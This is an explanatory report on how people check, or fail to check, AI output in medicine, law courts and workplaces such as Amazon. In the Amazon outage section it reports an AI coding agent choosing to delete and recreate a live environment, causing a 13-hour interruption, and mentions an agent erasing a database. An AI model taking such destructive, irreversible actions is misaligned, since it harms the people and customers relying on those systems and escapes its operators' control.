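In a companion test to the mole experiment, Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI advice had almost no effect on the accuracy of 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the skin disease in a photograph without any patient history. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Correct advice could help much more, and overall accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points.

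The 320 medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more often than the doctors did, which is a better sign that experience helps. But the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points when they saw its verdict with a written explanation before making their own diagnosis. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, therefore says that doctors' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

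Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more in a task that doctors could do well alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which may have led the radiologists to expect later ones to be right too.

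AI explanations may help beginners too little to offset the risk of misleading them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

There is little evidence on whether doctors' experience affects how much they benefit from newer models. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 42 orthopaedic doctors and found no clear difference in benefit between intermediate and senior doctors, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

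### What doctors lose by rejecting good advice

Doctors using CORA missed more than three times as many right answers through underreliance as through overreliance. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so doctors would have scored about five percentage points higher by always following it. They failed to correct their answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA was right and they had been wrong, and they switched to CORA's wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the reverse was true.

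Earlier trials also found that a model helped doctors less than its own score would suggest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

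Later results are better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested showing 70 clinicians an AI's opinion either before or after they gave their own. The two groups averaged 85% and 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. Neither group was clearly better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, also describes a 2025 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer.

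These trials don't show that hospitals should let the model decide alone, because someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. The models in the Oxford study also did well with complete written scenarios, but much worse when a member of the public had to supply the facts. A doctor can collect that information better than most patients can, and a model's score on a written case doesn't measure this skill.

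### Results with real patients

Doctors may use advice differently when they are responsible for the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers then tested whether a program could tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and the program did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they weighed them carefully or paid them little attention.

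A larger trial in Kenya examined what happened to patients afterwards. Penda Health, a network of clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes as a safety net that checks a clinician's work at key points, such as the diagnosis. GPT-4o reviewed the electronic notes of half of the clinical officers at 16 clinics, according to Michigan Public (2026). One of them, Njeri, said the tool had helped her catch an illness in a child who otherwise "would have just gone home." A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

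The trial included more than 9,600 patients. ReachMD reports that the tool improved clinicians' decisions and records, and that antibiotic-related costs were lower. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% with standard care, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Better decisions may not have changed short-term outcomes because most patients recover from common illnesses anyway. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit or harm. With only about 200 failures, the difference of 0.2 percentage points has a margin of error of at least 0.6 points, so the true effect could be a fall in failures of about a fifth or a rise of about two-fifths. The benefits might also be smaller in richer countries, where care without AI is already good. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world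 primary care trial*, a researcher calls for the tool to be tested in those countries.

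## Lawyers who file invented citations after repeated warnings

A lawyer can find out within a minute whether a court case exists, while a doctor often can't find out during an appointment whether a chatbot's diagnosis is right. Lawyers also know they have a professional duty to check, and a judge can punish them by name if they don't. Court filings are therefore a fairly clear test of whether people check an AI system's work when they easily can and have strong reasons to.

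### How a model invents a case

A legal citation follows a strict pattern that gives the names of the parties, the volume and page of a published series of decisions, the court and the year. A language model has learned this pattern from real citations in its training text. When a lawyer asks for a case that supports an argument, the model writes something that fits the pattern. For a famous case, the correct name and numbers are usually the most likely continuation. For an obscure point, the model may have no such case to reproduce, but it can still combine a plausible surname, an airline and a page number into a citation, which lawyers call a hallucination.

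One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge as a member of the court. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the volume and page number given for *Varghese* led to a different case.

Legal research products use retrieval to guard against invented citations. The software first searches a database of real decisions, then gives the model passages to write from. The model can still misquote a real case or misdescribe what the court decided.

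Anyone can look up a citation in a free database such as CourtListener, and searching the decision for a quoted phrase takes little longer. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for such checks. Checking whether a case supports an argument takes more work because someone has to read the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that misrepresentations of real cases are much harder to detect than citations to the wrong case.

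### The first well-known case

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers represented a man suing an airline over an injury. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. On 1 March 2023 they filed a document that cited at least six invented decisions. The airline's lawyers questioned whether the cases existed, and the court demanded copies. The two lawyers supplied copies that ChatGPT had also written.

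The ABA Journal reports that they began to admit the truth on 25 May. One of them testified that he had been "operating under the false perception" that ChatGPT couldn't make up cases. In June Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion.

Castel attached the *Varghese* opinion to his decision as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first loaded the opinion's full text, with links. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer could have found the fake opinion where she would normally check.

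### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, lists court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. The list has grown quickly.

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| About May 2025 | 129 |
| January 2026 | 719 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest total. Vaquill, which sells legal software, reports that 1,492 of the October entries, or 68%, came from the United States. Charlotin says his coverage is especially strong there because court information is more accessible, so the true share is probably lower. According to UNC Law Library, people representing themselves accounted for about 60% of the American cases in June and lawyers for about 40%. That implies roughly 420 cases involving lawyers,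 compared with the 239 Elrod cited in February.

The list generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses errors that nobody caught and errors that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. That denominator is too broad to show how risky AI is, because many court cases probably never involve a brief with citations. The number of filings written with AI would be more useful, but it is unknown.

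Without the total number of AI-assisted briefs, a growing list of briefs with invented citations doesn't show whether the error rate is rising or falling. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 2% contain an invented case. The next year they file 50,000, and 1% do. The number of bad briefs rises from 200 to 500, although the rate has halved.

Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure the rate directly, using millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots. A modest number of invented cases could go unnoticed among so many human errors, and the researchers found it very hard to tell the two apart. Many of the human errors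 are also less serious than invented cases, since a reader can often find the intended case despite a typo.

The database's quarterly counts have fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, but decisions also enter the database late. By the current figures, about 1,500 decisions date from before 23 April 2026, but the database listed only 1,333 at that time, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026). If a similar number of recent decisions are missing now, much of the decline will disappear as they are added.

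The kind of error may be changing too. Elrod wrote that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Courts and opponents are less likely to notice these, so fewer recorded incidents wouldn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

### A sentencing appeal drafted with CoCounsel

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how such errors get into a brief. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes and was appealing a sentence made longer because of a leadership role. Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, represented him at public expense.

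Howe had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw, to create a first draft of his brief. He worked on the draft for six hours, then submitted it with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", which made the judges suspicious. They found three quotations that don't appear in the sources cited. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar penalty in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had in fact upheld the penalty.

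All the cited cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the false quotations, but searching the decisions for the quoted words would have. The judges held that Howe should have supervised the AI's work himself or had another lawyer do it, rather than relying on "staff". They removed him from the appeal, so Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. They also denied Howe payment and referred him for possible discipline, though they gave him credit for promptly admitting his mistake.

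### A government lawyer who blamed a draft

Rudy Renfer, an assistant United States attorney, was less forthcoming. He was defending the Department of Defense against a lawsuit over medication covered by its health programme. His opponent, Derence Fivehouse, pointed out that Renfer's brief contained false quotations and misdescribed several cases. One citation referred to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

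Renfer first told the court that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft, and he didn't mention AI. He admitted using an AI tool only when the judge questioned him under oath about each error. He said he "panicked" on 22 December 2025 after discovering that he had saved another document over his draft, and used AI to catch up. He filed the brief the next day, although it wasn't due until 30 December.

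Judge Robert Numbers of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found this explanation not credible in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). He concluded that Renfer had knowingly submitted false material, because Renfer had chosen to use AI and then filed its output without checking it. Renfer had already lost his job, so the judge limited the penalty to a public reprimand.

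### Errors at a large firm and in judges' offices

More staff and more formal rules don't reliably prevent these errors. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion. The motion contained several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The firm had AI policies and training, but its staff hadn't followed them. A second review also missed the errors, and opposing lawyers found them.

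Two American judges have made similar admissions. An intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting order contained invented quotations. A clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order that referred to parties and allegations unconnected to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). Wingate wrote to the Senate that drafts in his office normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. Neals said his office already had a policy against such use of AI.

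Some people may cite AI output without choosing to use an AI tool. In England, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

### How often legal tools make mistakes

The table combines results from two sets of tests that used different questions. The first three rows come from *Large Legal Fictions*, which tested general-purpose models on more than 800,000 questions. The last three come from a test that includes legal research products. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives both sets of results.

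| System | Year of version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 43% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 2024 | 33% |
| Lexis+ AI | 2024 | 17% |

Magesh and colleagues carried out the second test in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted any answer with a false statement as a hallucination, so their figures include errors other than invented cases. For example, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. An answer without hallucinations can also be unhelpful. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

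These versions are now old, and Magesh and colleagues didn't test the version of CoCounsel that Howe used. Results for newer general-purpose models are mixed. LLRX describes fairly consistent improvement with each generation, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a more recent test of eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is no longer current either, so the test doesn't show the error rate of the models lawyers use today.

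### Why lawyers didn't check

The lawyers in these decisions were explaining themselves to judges who could punish them, and lawyers who checked their citations don't appear, so the decisions are better evidence against a lawyer's excuse than for it.

In 2023, lawyers could plausibly say they didn't know that AI tools invent citations. In *Fletcher*, decided in February 2026, Judge Elrod wrote that ignorance was no longer an excuse. Heather Hersh had filed a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She blamed publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges couldn't find the quotations in the free databases she named, and they fined her $2,500. A lawyer in a New York appeal had an even weaker claim to ignorance. His papers contained 23 fake citations, and he filed many of them after someone had alerted him to the problem, according to NYSBA's *Beyond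 the Mirage*.

Renfer filed his brief a week early, so time pressure doesn't explain it, and Howe spent six hours on his draft. Time pressure is more plausible in a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, where the local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but spared him the $3,000 sanctions the other two received. Neither Howe nor Renfer blamed pressure from an employer to use AI.

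Vendors have given lawyers reasons to trust legal AI tools. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* quotes Lexis advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Charlotin found that most of the main vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). Trust in a specialist product could explain Howe's mistake, though he told the court only that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. The reported incidents came largely from consumer chatbots, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), so trust in specialist products can't explain most cases.

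Reliance on someone else's check fits several of the cases better. Howe relied on his staff, while Sullivan & Cromwell and Wingate's office had review procedures that failed to stop the errors. When several people are supposed to check a document, each may assume another has done it.

Another possible reason is that most citations in an AI draft may be correct, so checking one usually turns up no error. The lawyer in the New York appeal told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. If a tenth of the citations are wrong and the errors are spread at random, a lawyer who checks five has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of finding no error, and could then become more confident in a bad brief.

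### What courts have tried

Most fines have been small. Judge Numbers cites examples between $1,000 and $6,000. Lawyers can also lose work and reputation. In a bankruptcy dispute, the majority of a federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care, over a dissent that called for sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. But Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a penalty and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

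Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. The Fifth Circuit considered making people certify that they hadn't used AI or that a human had checked its output, but dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings. In May 2026, however, Florida's supreme court began requiring people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. California requires its courts to adopt policies on AI, and its State Bar has proposed an explicit duty for lawyers to verify citations.

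There is little evidence that any of this works. The number of recorded cases kept growing for years after *Mata*, despite the publicity and fines, but it might have grown faster without them. The recent decline could reflect stricter courts, better tools or late entries in the database. A more informative study would compare filings in Florida before and after the new rule, and with filings in a similar state. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal for courts to report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would improve the count of punished cases but miss undetected errors.

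Courts can also make citation checks harder to skip. According to the AI Incident Database, Wingate now requires a printout of every cited case and a second clerk's review of every draft. Printouts help only if they come from a reliable source. The lawyers in *Mata*, for example, supplied copies that ChatGPT had written. The Sixth Circuit avoided this problem by ordering Howe to get his copies from Westlaw or Lexis.

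Someone still has to read the copies and correct the argument. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, another Delaware case, lawyers admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief the day after their opponents complained. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyers had removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

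## Employers that require their staff to use AI

A lawyer can usually decide whether to use an AI tool for a brief, but many office workers have less choice because their managers set targets for AI use and track who meets them.

An employer can require staff to use AI without pressing them to skip checking its output. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a task takes an engineer 60 minutes by hand. With AI, she needs 10 minutes to generate the work and 25 to check it, so she saves 25 minutes and still checks it fully. If her manager then expects twice as many tasks, she has 30 minutes for each, which leaves only 20 for the check. Checking can therefore get worse even when the tool saves time. Even without a higher workload, a requirement to use AI can cause harm if staff follow it on work that the tool does badly, because even a careful check misses some errors.

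### Targets and league tables at Amazon

Amazon is a well-documented example, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees and the company disputes parts of it. Employees told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Bansal (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen current and former staff for the Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. They described dashboards that show managers which AI tools their teams use and how often. One engineer said her team's principal engineer checked his dashboard every day.

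An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company doesn't mandate the use of AI tools. That may be accurate, since a target for a group doesn't require each member to use them, but the difference may not matter much to an engineer whose boss checks the dashboard daily.

Amazon also had a leaderboard, KiroRank, that scored staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's coding agent. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that some employees ran AI on trivial tasks to raise the number of text tokens they used. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon later shut the leaderboard down, according to HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

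At Meta, an employee built a similar table covering about 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million per worker, far more text than anyone could read in a month. Such a total can come from useful work by agents or from pure waste, so it is weak evidence of what the company gained.

Amazon told employees that their token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway. One of Bansal's interviewees said that promotion forms now include a question about how the candidate used AI. Amazon says it doesn't instruct managers to consider AI use when they evaluate people.

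In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). In it, Terkowitz calls token use and adoption rates "deeply flawed" measures that could do harm as targets, but adds that they correlate well with results. The correlation doesn't show that more AI use produces better results, because the most productive engineers may also be the most eager to try new tools. According to Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, Terkowitz tells engineers that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing". He also recommends watching the tenth percentile of adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools. An engineer who reports that AI doesn't help could therefore end up in the group managers are watching.

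### Job cuts, workloads and rivals

Workloads put more direct pressure on staff to skip checks than usage targets do. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would let the company employ fewer corporate staff. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that October and another 16,000 in January. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Jassy attributed the October cuts to culture, while a company memo about them cited "transformative technology".

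A company that cuts jobs before a tool has proved useful may have too few people left to check the tool's work. Expecting more work from the same staff too early can cause the same problem. One Amazon engineer said she had heard that her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools", according to eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms*. She said the tools weren't making up the difference.

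Fear of rivals adds to the pressure. Jassy has warned staff about startups that work "seven days a week, 15 hours a day", and Terkowitz writes that engineers who don't learn to use AI risk being left behind. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to show that its own developers use it.

Some pressure may be reasonable. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. But he called Amazon's contest unhealthy, because people will use more of a resource if they are told that using more of it will make them succeed.

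### What Amazon disputes about its outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let Kiro change a system customers use to explore their costs. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem.

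Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. These accounts are compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive step and badly set permissions can fail to stop it. A similar combination erased PocketOS's database.

In March 2026, Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents in one week. In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The newspaper later reported that the reference to AI had been removed from the note before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the recent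 incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI cause the December outage? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Wrongly set access controls caused it, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence |
| Did an AI tool disrupt AWS a second time? | Employees described an earlier outage involving another assistant, Amazon Q | It first said that both cases were user error and that the other one didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false" |
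| What part did AI play in the shop's outages? | The briefing note listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend | One recent incident involved AI advice, and none involved AI-written code |
| Did Amazon add approval rules for AI? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | It added no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI |

The briefing note on the shop's outages covered incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covers a few outages in a single week. Its statement that none of them involved AI-written code also does not rule out a role for AI, because an engineer who acts on a tool's wrong advice is relying on AI even if she writes all the code herself.

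After the December outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. According to NDTV, which cites Business Insider, in March it began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the aim as "controlled friction". As reported, the rules apply to changes to particular systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, so they don't contradict Amazon's denial that it added approvals specifically for AI.

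None of these accounts shows that the 80% target caused an outage. The engineer in December might have used Kiro without the target. Some engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, a claim Amazon also disputes. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, outsiders would need the number of incidents per change, with and without AI, for similar work.

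### How many workers skip the check

*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries that the University of Melbourne ran with KPMG. It can include people who did this only once, with a trivial email, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI output goes unchecked.

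Some unchecked work is consequential, though. Lockey and Gillespie mention a A$440,000 report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the federal government. The firm apologised after readers found multiple AI-generated errors in it.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) gives a better idea of when people check. In the study, 319 knowledge workers described 936 times they had used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The data rely on people's memory of their own thinking, and people may not remember accepting an answer without a second thought.

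Surveys commissioned by vendors warrant more caution. WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, commissioned a survey of 2,037 working American adults. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it works on the first try. Half said they had spent longer getting AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand.

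WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, sees overconfidence in these answers, but a worker can also be confident because she knows the tool usually needs several attempts. The survey also found that the share of workers who admit to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026.

These surveys don't show how much employers contribute to unchecked AI use. A worker may skip a check because of a deadline, but also out of habit or because an error wouldn't matter. To separate these reasons, researchers could compare similar teams with and without usage targets and count the errors that reach customers.

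### Why checking has no clear end

Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, describes the "verification burden" in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). This is the time and mental effort people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and suitable. Someone writing a report generally knows when it is good enough to stop, but someone checking one doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

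Suppose a report contains eight errors and a reviewer finds half of the remaining errors each time she reads it. After three readings, one error is left. If she has an even chance of finding it on the next reading and finds nothing, she can't tell whether the report is clean or she missed something. When she should stop depends on how much harm an undetected error would do and how many errors are left, which she doesn't know.

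Feigh adds other reasons why people stop checking too early. Finding an error creates more work, because someone has to correct it and check the correction. In research she cites, people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix took more effort. Checking also produces little visible progress, since someone may spend an hour on it and find nothing wrong. And people remember text they only read less well than text they wrote, so it is harder for them to notice when a later paragraph contradicts an earlier one.

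The checking often falls on someone other than the person who saved time. An Amazon engineer whom Bansal calls Denny heard a teammate say that an AI agent had saved about a week of work on a feature. Denny looked at the code review and found dozens of comments from colleagues about basic problems. The teammate may have estimated his own time correctly, but he left out the time his colleagues spent on the review.

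Organisations can try to reduce this work by having AI do some of the checking. Another Amazon employee said that instructors in several training sessions had told staff they could simply ask the AI to check its own work. However, *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to judge an AI's answers, some alone and some with an AI assistant. Overall accuracy was 62.5% for people working alone and 61.7% or 64.5% for those with help, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7% of the mistakes, compared with 20.6% for those with help.

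Experienced reviewers can also become overloaded. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that if these reviewers resign, employers may replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its work quickly. Companies would still have a person checking the output, but that person would catch fewer errors, and fewer experts would remain to train new reviewers.

### Time saved and time spent

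AI can save a lot of time, so pressure from employers isn't the only reason people adopt it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let about half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The tasks were short and didn't require knowledge of a particular company, which probably made the output easier to check.

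In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. But most estimates of time saved come from asking workers, who may misjudge it as these developers did.

In the Work AI Index, a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, respondents said AI saved them 11 hours a week. They also said they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising it and fixing its mistakes, rawveg writes in *Botsitting*. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, published the survey with academics from several universities.

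The net saving is 4.6 hours if the 11 hours don't already account for that extra work, and the full 11 hours if they do. Workday, another software vendor, reports that people spend 37% of the time AI saves them correcting its output, according to HR Headquarters. Both estimates leave a net gain on average, although some tasks may take longer with AI.

Employers can easily miss the time staff spend checking AI output. In Rawveg's example, a task that used to take 20 minutes takes five minutes to generate and 15 to check. A dashboard that records only tool use shows a five-minute task, and a manager who sets workloads by that figure leaves no time for checking.

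Evidence on how AI changes the working day is mixed. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, and most reported no change in mental effort. *Is AI Productivity Prompting Burnout?* (McGraw Hill, 2026) reports a separate survey of about 1,500 workers, one in seven of whom had felt mentally tired from juggling AI tools.

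Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled and their uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Other changes in their jobs could explain part of this.

In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, according to The Next Web. Checking AI output may have offset some of the gains, but the gains may also have been too recent or too concentrated in a few jobs to show up in national figures.

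### A government push with conditions

Governments also press their staff to adopt AI, including for decisions about people's rights. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, told agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove barriers to it. Its memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets extra conditions for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These can include decisions about government benefits.

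For these uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must also train its operators, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop the use unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

These conditions deal directly with checking, unlike a target for weekly use. An appeal can also reveal errors that an official missed, but only if the affected person notices a problem and has the time and knowledge to challenge it. The memorandum doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each case, so an agency could train its staff properly and still give them too many cases to check.

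## Whether more capable models reduce the harm

Pressure to use AI would do less harm if the systems rarely made mistakes. Newer models make fewer mistakes on most tests, and failures per message fell in the coding logs between early 2025 and April 2026. But total harm also depends on how many tasks people hand over to AI and how many errors they catch, and a better model can change both.

### Accuracy and reliability over 24 months

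An ordinary test gives the same score to two agents that each complete 60% of their tasks, even if one fails more predictably than the other. If an agent always succeeds on the same 60 tasks in 100, its users can learn to do the other 40 themselves. If it succeeds on any given task about six times in ten, its users have to check everything.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured this difference in agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, simulated technical faults, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

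Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

Consistency depends on p, the share of repeated runs in which an agent succeeds at one task. The variance of such pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The researchers divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

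consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A success rate of 0.9 gives 0.64 and a rate of 0.8 gives 0.36, so occasional failures lower the score a lot. In an earlier draft, a mistake in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. The researchers corrected it after readers pointed it out, and reliability still lagged behind accuracy under the corrected formula.

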